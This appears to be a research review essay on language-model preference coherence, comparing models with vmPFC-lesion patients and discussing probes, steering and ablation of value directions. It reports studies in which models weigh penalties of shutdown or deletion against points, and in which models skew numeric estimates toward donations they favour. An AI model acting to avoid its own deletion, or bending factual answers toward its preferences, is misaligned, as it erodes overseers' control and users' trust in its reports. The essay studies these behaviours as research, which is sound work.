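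Birnbaum's imaginary person passed the mixture test because two opposite cycles averaged out. A model would pass the same way if reversing the order of the options reversed its cycle. Something similar happened when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's 12 sets. Four of the five models appeared to share almost the same moral ranking, with violations of physical care worst and disloyalty least bad. None of Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12 sets fit a mixture of rankings, but their average did. Three of the four averaged rankings matched none of their own model's separate rankings, and the fourth, GPT-5.2's, matched its ranking in only one of the six versions.

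Reversing the options changed the ranking, or the particular violations of transitivity, in 26 of 30 comparisons. The results for Gemini, Grok 4.1 and Llama 4 look odd. All nine rankings they produced in the original order placed disloyalty among the two least serious violations, but all eight they produced in the reversed order placed it among the three most serious. This would happen if the models tended to answer with the same number whichever option it stood for. It would also happen if someone had made a mistake in recording which number stood for which option, which researchers could check because the data are public. Such a mistake wouldn't change the 36, 8 and 13 in the table, because a reversed ranking is still a ranking.

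All five models answered without reasoning first. Reasoning made most of the models in the ladder study more coherent, so it might do the same for these five.

### Responses to higher stakes

A model with coherent preferences should usually respond when an option's drawbacks grow. In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) had eight models play a game in which choosing 1, 2 or 3 earned that many points. In five versions, choosing 3 also carried a penalty: reduced computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight, shutdown or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, choosing 2 earned the model free time. The researchers varied the penalty or reward from 0 to 10 and asked each question 50 times.

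Only five of the 48 combinations of model and version showed what the researchers call meaningful preference coherence, a large shift in choices that went steadily in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5, for example, chose 3 until the chance of deletion reached about 50 percent and then stopped. They found no trade-off in 26 combinations.

The experiment didn't test transitivity, so five out of 48 doesn't estimate how often models have transitive preferences. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's choices were the same at every level. A model that always takes the 3 points may rank points above everything else on offer, and the prompt said that the goal was to maximize points. The classification also counts even small reversals against a trade-off, although with 50 answers per level, chance alone can cause them. As the restriction on its capabilities grew, GPT-4o's rate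 for its main choice varied by 90 percentage points, one of the largest effects in the study, but the researchers classified the trade-off as weak because the rate didn't move steadily in one direction.

### Preferred outcomes as incentives

Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer. They first fitted utilities to seven models' choices among policies and among numbers of people or animals saved. The fits predicted 94.4 percent of held-out choices on average, slightly more than the 92.0 percent that Mazeika and colleagues reported for GPT-4o. Zhou and Ackerman used a setting that makes a model give its most probable answer, so the 94.4 percent measures how well the choices fit a ranking but not how much the answers would vary without that setting.

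The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical failures, and translated Chinese passages. Each prompt described a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's text won. The researchers paired texts written for outcomes in the top third of a model's ranking with texts written for outcomes in the bottom third. Three AI judges compared the paired texts without seeing the incentives.

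| What differed between the prompts | How often the first text won (ties excluded) |
|---|---|
| Preferred outcome against dispreferred outcome | 51.2% |
| Strong plea for effort against no plea | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The preferred outcome made no significant difference to the work for any of the 28 combinations of model and task, whereas the plea for effort improved it in 25. So the models could write better, and the judges could detect the improvement. Outcomes that were further apart in a model's ranking didn't have a larger effect, and letting the models reason before writing essays didn't help either. A small effect is still possible, because the judges declared more than half of the main comparisons ties and the uncertainty in the average allows a win rate of up to 53.6 percent.

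Zhou and Ackerman call this a utility–behaviour gap. Similarly, people with vmPFC damage could rate a food they were tired of as less pleasant but kept choosing the action that produced it. In both cases, a normal-looking evaluation fails to guide what the person or model does. However, even a person who loved giraffes might not write a better essay to save them if they doubted that the sponsor existed. But models also did worse work when success would fund something harmful (last row of the table), so some evaluations of outcomes do seem to affect the quality of their writing.

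Other experiments have found preferences affecting behaviour. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The user added that an estimate above a certain number would trigger a donation, to a good cause in one version and a bad cause in another. Most models shifted their estimates towards triggering the good donation. The researchers also recorded which leisure activities the models said they preferred, then separately asked them to pick between two activities at random for a user. Several models tended to pick the ones they had said they preferred. In an exploratory experiment, models also put more effort into completing a money transfer when they favoured the recipient, the opposite of what Zhou and Ackerman's result would suggest.

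In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) gave choices consequences by requiring 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked. Models chose the shorter version of a task more often when the task was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Choice cycles were rarer in more capable models, which extends the finding of Mazeika and colleagues to choices that the models had to act on. Several models strongly favoured options presented in one position, and the researchers had to remove that bias statistically.

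A model's preferences can thus affect which task it chooses, or shift its estimates, without making it write better for a reward. This is possibly because choosing a task or giving an estimate can reflect a preference through a single word or number, while better writing requires the preference to influence hundreds of words. A preference may also be weaker in one setting than in another. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models gave more weight to a partner's payoff and to the environment in questionnaire-style choices than in strategic games.

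The answer options also affect how consistent a model appears. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared the values models stated with their choices in specific dilemmas. The two matched more closely when models could give a neutral answer about their values, because this removed weak preferences from the comparison. When models could also decline to choose in the dilemmas, the correlation fell to near zero or below, because they declined so often. As with the patients, forced choices can't show whether a model's preferences are complete.

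### A test protocol based on the patient studies

No single study described here separates random wavering, the effects of wording and order, circular preferences, and answers that don't guide action. A researcher could separate them by combining parts of the patient experiments with the best controls from the AI studies.

1. **Repeat a few pairs many times.** Choose five options that the model values about equally, as Yu and colleagues did. Ask about each of the ten pairs 20 times in each order and in each of four wordings, starting a new conversation every time. This takes 1,600 questions.
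2. **Check the labels.** Offer the model the same option under both labels. If it isn't biased towards a label or position, it should pick each half the time, a check that *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* also uses. In a separate run, let the model answer that it has no preference.
3. **Add a factual task of equal difficulty.** The model could compare the populations of five cities, with the cities close enough in size that its answers vary about as much as its preferences do. If it also produces cycles there, the problem isn't specific to values. The patient studies never quite achieved this match.
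4. **Score variability.** If a model picks A over B with probability p, two answers to the same question differ with probability 2p(1 − p). Calculate this within each wording and order before pooling. Suppose p is 0.9 in one order and 0.1 in the other. The score is 0.18 in each order but 0.5 for the pooled answers, so the remaining 0.32 comes from the order and not from wavering.
5. **Score intransitivity separately.** Within each wording and order, test whether the choice rates fit a mixture of rankings, allowing for sampling error. Then check whether the same cycle appears in the other wordings. Run the analysis on simulated choosers as well, including one that tosses coins and one that follows a fixed cycle, to see what the test can detect.

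The scores would distinguish several kinds of chooser that a simple count of cycles mixes together.

| Variability within a wording and order | Fit to rankings | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Low | The same ranking throughout | Stable, coherent preferences |
| High | A mixture of rankings fits throughout | Unstable but transitive preferences, as in the patients, or no preference |
| Low | A different ranking for each wording or order | Preferences that depend on how the question is asked |
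| Low | The same cycle throughout | Circular preferences |

The final step is to check whether the preferences guide action. The researcher would use the model's answers to predict which of two tasks it will choose when it has to carry out its choice, and whether it will work harder when success brings about an outcome it prefers. The effort test needs a comparison like Zhou and Ackerman's plea for effort, to show that the model could have done better. Suppose the plea improves the work but the prospect of a preferred outcome doesn't, and the answers also fail to predict which task the model chooses. Then there is little reason to think that the answers, though consistent, describe what the model will try to bring about.

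## Whether language models contain a valuation system

### Sutskever's patient and the value function

In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever described a man who could no longer feel any emotion after brain damage from a stroke or an accident. The man was still articulate and did well on tests, but he took hours to decide which socks to wear and made very bad financial decisions. Sutskever didn't name him, but the story resembles EVR's, although EVR's damage came from a tumour.

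Sutskever suggested that "the value function of humans is modulated by emotions in some important way", and that evolution built this in. In reinforcement learning, an AI system learns by trying things and receiving rewards. Suppose a model writes a proof in thousands of steps and then receives a grade. In the simplest kind of training, that one grade is the training signal for every step, so the model learns nothing until it finishes the proof. A value function, V, speeds up learning by estimating how much reward to expect from the current situation. If the estimate was 0.6 before a step and 0.2 after it, the step was probably a mistake:

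V(after) − V(before) = 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4.

The model can learn from this drop straight away. Sutskever's example is losing a piece at chess, which shows long before the game ends that something has gone wrong.

His point is about efficient learning, not transitive choice. He said that "anything you can do with a value function, you can do without", only more slowly. The patients' trouble with reversal learning therefore fits his argument better than their inconsistent choices do, since an agent with a good value function should quickly learn that a previously rewarded option no longer brings rewards. A value function might also make choices more coherent, because it gives every situation a single number, but the choices would vary if its estimates did. Developers can use a value function during training and leave it out of the finished model.

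*Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), a commentary, raises two doubts about the story. The man may have lost only part of his emotional life, and the damage may also have harmed his cognition. The patient studies support both. Some patients with vmPFC damage still rate winning money as pleasant, and the VMF patients in the 2012 experiment had weaker working memory than healthy people.

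Sutskever thought a model might acquire something like a value function from pre-training, though he wasn't sure. There is some evidence that emotion-like signals already influence models' choices. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) identified patterns of internal activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that correspond to emotion concepts. In one test, the model chose between pairs of activities from a set of 64, some appealing and some repugnant. The patterns predicted which activities it preferred, and strengthening a pattern while the model read about an activity changed how much it preferred that activity. These results don't show that the model would choose less consistently without the patterns.

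### A direction that predicts and controls choices

A language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations, which its layers update one after another. Researchers can read information from these numbers with a linear probe, a formula that multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results:

estimated utility = w · x + b.

Here x is the list of activations, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. Moving the activations in the direction of w raises the estimate.

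Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026), in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, used such a probe to look for an evaluative representation, an internal state that tracks how favourable something is to the model, such as whether an ice cream is good, rather than what it is like, such as whether it is cold. They had Google's Gemma-3-27B and Alibaba's Qwen-3.5-122B choose between pairs of tasks from a set of 6,000, which included everyday requests, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They fitted a utility to each task, then trained a probe to predict that utility from the model's activations when it read only that task.

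On new tasks, Gemma's predicted and fitted utilities had a correlation of 0.867, so the probe accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the fitted utilities. When the researchers trained the probe on 13 topics and tested it on a fourteenth, the correlation was 0.834. Qwen's correlations on the same two tests were 0.943 and 0.872.

This is good evidence of a common scale, because one set of weights works for topics as different as coding and fiction. The probe also estimates a task's value when no alternative is offered, so it resembles the monkey neurons whose response to one juice doesn't depend on what the other juice is.

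A probe might instead succeed by detecting a task's topic, so the researchers changed the model's preferences without changing the tasks. In one test, they added instructions such as "you adore cheese", and the changes in the probe's estimates had a correlation of about 0.95 with the changes in the model's choices. In another, they gave the model a ten-sentence biography and changed only the sentence about the character's interests. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the probe's estimate rose more for the matching task than for any of the other 49.

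The researchers also prompted Gemma to play an evil character. The probe normally scored harmful tasks 4.52 points below harmless ones on the same topics, but with the evil character it scored them 1.15 points above. The scores from a probe trained on a separate model that only encodes text did not reverse. The reversal appeared only in Gemma, and only when the activations came from the end of the model's own reply.

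The researchers tested whether the direction affects choices by steering, which means changing a model's activations while it runs. They added the direction to the activations for one task in a pair and subtracted it from those for the other. Gemma's chance of choosing a given task was about 1 percent when they steered against it and about 99 percent when they steered towards it. A random direction of the same strength had no effect. They chose the range of strengths after seeing the results, but that could hardly explain an effect this large. Steering only one of the two tasks produced about half the change.

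The same method barely worked on Qwen. In a pilot with ten pairs, steering at a similar strength changed the rate of choosing a task by at most 6 percentage points, compared with 94 on Gemma, and much stronger steering changed it by no more than 17. Yet the probe predicted Qwen's preferences better than Gemma's, so accurate prediction does not guarantee that steering will work.

Different characters share some of this scale. Steering with a probe trained on the ordinary assistant also shifted Gemma's choices from about 5 percent to about 95 percent, on average, when it played six other characters. The probe predicted these characters' preferences less well. For the evil character, the correlation was only 0.243, though the assistant's own utilities would have done worse, at −0.146. When the researchers retrained Qwen to be sadistic instead of prompting it, the probe barely predicted its preferences.

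A model could therefore use one scale but rank the options on it differently for each character. If its character changed between answers, its choices could fit the mixture of rankings that Chawla and colleagues propose, even though every choice used the same direction.

Other things besides the scale also influence the answer. Gemma appears to store its choice at the marker that closes the user's turn. The researchers copied the activations at that marker from a prompt that listed the same two tasks in the opposite order, and the model usually switched its choice (about 84 percent of the time in one set of prompts). When they copied the activations into a prompt about two unrelated tasks, the model still switched about 31 percent of the time. Part of what it stores is therefore a position, such as "the second option", which may help explain why the order of the options affects models' answers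 so much.

### Units that predict a correct answer

Other researchers use "value" to mean the chance that a model will succeed, as in reinforcement learning. Xu, Yuksekgonul and Zou (2026), in *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models*, trained a small network to predict from a model's activations whether the model would answer a question correctly. The network could do this before the model had written anything, and it did about as well when they kept less than 1 percent of its inputs. They call the remaining inputs "value neurons", where a neuron is one number in the list of activations.

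The predictions were better than chance but not very accurate. Across four models and two sets of questions, a question the model answered correctly scored higher than one it answered incorrectly about 67 percent of the time. Guessing would achieve 50 percent, and using question length alone achieved 62.

Setting the value neurons to zero did far more damage than this modest accuracy might suggest. The researchers zeroed 1 percent of the units in one layer at a time of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model that normally solves 75.2 percent of MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems. For comparison, they zeroed the same share of units chosen at random or by Wanda, a method that ranks parts of a network by importance.

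| Layer | Value neurons | Random units | Units chosen by Wanda |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 37.0% | 77.0% | 74.8% |
| 3 | 13.6% | 73.4% | 48.2% |
| 4 | 29.4% | 73.8% | 67.0% |
| 5 | 1.2% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The damage seemed specific to reasoning. Setting the value neurons in layer 2 to zero lowered accuracy on easier mathematics problems from 93.0 to 52.8 percent and on science questions from 82.2 to 66.2 percent. Accuracy on two tests of factual recall changed little, from 42.6 to 46.2 percent on one and from 27.2 to 24.2 percent on the other.

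Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. A probe trained on different attempts at the problems might pick out different units. The chosen units might also have unusually large activations, in which case zeroing them could damage the model even if they are unrelated to value.

The comparison between reasoning and recall has two further problems. The recall tests covered only layer 2, where the loss on MATH500 was smallest. The model might have failed to recall facts too if the researchers had zeroed the units in layer 5, where it could solve hardly any problems. Mathematics also takes many steps, while recalling a fact may take one, so a small general fault could look like a specific problem with reasoning. If the damage gave each step a 5 percent chance of failing, about 95 percent of one-step answers would survive, but only 36 percent (0.95^20) of 20-step solutions would.

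The study offers some support for Sutskever's idea that value estimates are useful partway through a task. The researchers identified a second group of units, "dopamine neurons", that track changes in the chance of success. They used these units to choose among four possible next steps as a model worked through MATH500 problems. Across three models, accuracy averaged 72.3 percent, compared with 66.1 percent with random choices.

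### A direction for being on the right track

Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey (2026), in *The Value Axis*, looked for a similar signal in Qwen3-8B. They generated 300 conversations about a guessing game in which a player rewrites paragraphs to meet a hidden rule, such as including a dash, and receives +1 or −1 after each attempt. They took the first paragraph after the player discovers the rule and subtracted the model's average activations before the dash from those after it. The resulting direction represents the change from not yet having succeeded to having succeeded.

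This direction, the value axis, tracked confidence on other tasks. On difficult mathematics problems, activations moved towards the low end just before the model backtracked with words such as "Wait". Steering towards the high end reduced backtracking, and steering towards the low end increased it. On programming problems, steering towards the high end produced shorter solutions with fewer comments.

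Training can also change what the model treats as success. The researchers trained 50 copies of the model to pick one word, such as "grapefruit", from a list of four or five. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of answers to make the preferred answer more likely and the other less likely. After training, the preferred word scored highest on the axis in 36.2 percent of trials, up from 21 percent. Copies that used their preferred word in variable names then wrote fewer comments in their code, as if they had become more confident about the programming itself.

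But the axis doesn't seem to control which option the model prefers. Jiang and colleagues report that raising the value of a word in the user's list did not make the model choose that word more often. They conclude that the axis reflects the model's confidence in what it is doing, not how desirable the word is. They caution that they studied mainly one small model and that an axis built from a single game may include features specific to that game.

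*Reinforcement Learning in Language Models Recruits a Shared Functional Welfare Axis* (Han, Chalmers and Izmailov, 2026) reports a related result. The researchers rewarded models for reaching one emoji in a maze and punished them for reaching another, choosing emoji with no obvious emotional meaning, such as a ruler and a card index. According to Han's summary, *How's it going*, the direction in the models' activations that separated rewarded from punished moves also separated positive from negative emotion concepts, and correct from incorrect answers to mathematics questions. Adding this direction to the activations of the original model, which had never seen the maze, changed its behaviour too. The researchers conclude that training used a signal the model already had for how well things are going.

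That signal may not guide choices until post-training. In *Language Models Act on Hidden Valence*, Berg and Kaiser (2026) had models write short passages about two places with meaningless names, such as "Zone K7". They then had the model reread the text, adding a pattern associated with positive or negative feelings only during the passages about one zone. They removed the pattern and asked which zone the model wanted to continue in. The more positive the pattern had been, the more the model favoured that zone, although the visible text was identical every time.

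In OLMo-2-32B, the effect was nearly absent in the base model and appeared mainly during DPO. A model might therefore acquire a sense of good and bad in pre-training, and post-training might connect it to choice. That would support part of step 5, because a base model could become very capable without its evaluations guiding its choices. But the evidence for this timing comes from a single model family. Berg and Kaiser also found no robust effect in Gemma-3-27B, whose choices Gilg and colleagues could control almost completely. The pattern for pleasant and unpleasant feelings may therefore differ from the one for preferred tasks.

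### Liking, expecting to succeed and reasoning well

Expecting to succeed at a task is different from preferring it. A chess player may be sure of beating a beginner and still rather play someone stronger. The models show a similar contrast. The real user requests that scored highest on the value axis in Qwen3-8B were for extracting information from a text in a fixed format, while Gemma's favourite tasks in the study by Gilg and colleagues included a comic story set in the world of a television series. The comparison is only suggestive because the models are different, but it would be a mistake to treat a measure of confidence as a measure of what a model prefers.

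The patients' problem concerned preferences. The question of which Monet someone likes better has no correct answer, so units that predict correct answers have no obvious role in that choice. Of the three signals, only Gilg and colleagues' preference direction is a good candidate for the valuation system in step 4.

The value neurons also lack the separation from reasoning that step 4 requires. VMF damage largely spares general mental abilities, but removing the value neurons left a model that could solve as few as 1.2 percent of the problems. If these neurons are a valuation system at all, they are one that reasoning depends on.

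The preference direction may not be fully separable from reasoning either. The probe gave clearly higher scores to true statements than to false ones, even though it had not been trained on factual questions. *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models* (Lu, Song and Wang, 2025) also reports a single direction that represents both how good something is and whether the model accepts a claim as true. Steering models along this direction led them to construct reasons for the favoured conclusion, even when this made them less accurate. If the same mechanism judges both what is good and what is true, it could keep a model's preferences consistent, but it would also make it hard to remove valuation without affecting reasoning.

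Steering also tests something different from damage. Like electrical stimulation of a monkey's orbitofrontal cortex, it can show that a signal controls choice, but not that choice depends on that signal, because changing a signal can alter choices that are normally made without it.

### What happened when researchers removed the direction

Gilg and colleagues did run one removal test. If h is the list of activations and w is the preference direction, scaled to length 1, removing the direction gives

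h′ = h − (h · w)w.

The researchers removed the direction from every token in one or more of Gemma's layers and asked the model to choose again, three times for each pair. Its majority choice stayed the same in 98 to 99 percent of pairs. When they removed random directions instead, it stayed the same in about 75 to 96 percent. They conclude that the direction isn't uniquely necessary and that other directions probably contribute to the choice.

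The information may have survived, so the result doesn't show that the model can choose coherently without a valuation system. Yuhang Jiang (2026) gives an example in *Refit the Probe*. Suppose a model records a value of 5 twice, as (5, 5), and a probe reads only the first number. Removing the probe's direction leaves (0, 5). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read the value from the second number, and so can the rest of the model.

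In experiments on models that tracked brackets and strings of binary digits, Jiang trained a new probe after each removal of a single direction, and it recovered the original accuracy in every case. He then removed directions one at a time until no linear probe could do better than chance. In two pretrained models, removing these signals, which had looked unimportant in the one-direction test, reduced performance by 71 and 89 percent, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by less than 3 percent.

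Gemma seems to have several copies of its preferences too. After Gilg and colleagues removed the preference direction, a new probe still predicted utilities almost as well for tasks on familiar topics, but it mostly failed on topics it had not seen in training. The remaining directions may therefore encode separate facts about what Gemma likes, such as enjoying fiction, with no common scale. A model could make sensible choices from such facts, much as a fly can rank mates without comparing them with anything else.

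Removing random directions did more harm than removing the preference direction, which is odd. Jiang found one case in which activations varied no more along a probe's direction than along a random one, so removing it took almost nothing away. Activations in Gemma may also vary little along the preference direction, which could explain why removing it had so little effect. Researchers could check this by comparing how much activations vary along the preference direction and along random ones.

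The test was also poor at detecting the problem that the patients had. Suppose a model always gives the same answer to each question, and the removal makes it give that answer only 92 percent of the time. The majority of three answers would still match the original in

0.92³ + 3 × 0.92² × 0.08 = 0.98

of pairs, which is what Gilg and colleagues observed. But the model would now choose the less preferred task 8 percent of the time, and two answers to the same question would differ about 15 percent of the time. The VMF patients' excess of inconsistent choices was only about half as large, so a similar effect in Gemma could easily have gone unnoticed.

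### The missing experiment

No one appears to have removed a model's preference signal, confirmed that the model could still reason, and then measured its preference variability and intransitivity separately. *Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026), which traces how Gemma-2-9B trades points against descriptions of pain and pleasure, lists removing the whole set of valence-related directions as future work. *The Echo Amplifies the Knowledge* (2026) borrows a simplified gambling task from studies of patients, but it adds emotional signals to a small model rather than removing them. A weak signal changed how the model described a path, but the signal had to be four times as strong to affect which path the model chose.

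Gemma-3-27B would be a good model for the experiment because its preference direction is known to control its choices. The researchers would remove directions until new probes could no longer predict its preferences on familiar or unfamiliar topics. They would need to do this in the layer where the signal first appears and in every layer after it, since later layers might otherwise rebuild the signal. They could also remove the directions gradually to see whether larger removals have larger effects.

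The experiment would need two controls. Removing an equal number of random directions would show how much harm any removal of that size does. Removing directions that predict only a task's topic would show how much harm comes from losing topic information. The second control is needed because the later directions in Gemma seem to contain information about topics, so deleting them might leave the model unable to tell what the tasks are. Its choices would then be erratic even if its ability to value the options were intact.

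The researchers would next check that the model's scores in mathematics and in the factual comparisons from the previous section's test protocol had fallen by no more than a point or two. If the model passed, they could use the rest of the protocol to test its preferences before and after the removal.

| Reasoning after removal | Preferences after removal | Implication |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | About as steady as before | Coherence doesn't depend on the removed signal |
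| Intact | More variable but transitive | The signal steadies preferences, as the VMF may in people |
| Intact | The same cycle in every wording | Transitivity depends on the signal, which would be strong support for step 4 |
| Impaired | Any result | The removal didn't separate valuation from reasoning |

If preferences became more variable, the researchers could put the removed activations back, whereas neurologists can't restore a patient's damaged brain tissue. Recovery would show that the missing signal caused the change, not some other effect of the procedure.

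Researchers could also repeat the experiment while letting the model reason in writing before each choice. If its choices were inconsistent when it answered immediately but became consistent again when it reasoned first, reasoning would have restored coherence without the valuation signal, which step 3 of the argument implies it can't do. If its choices stayed inconsistent even with reasoning, although the model could still solve hard problems, that would be better evidence for step 3 than any patient has provided.
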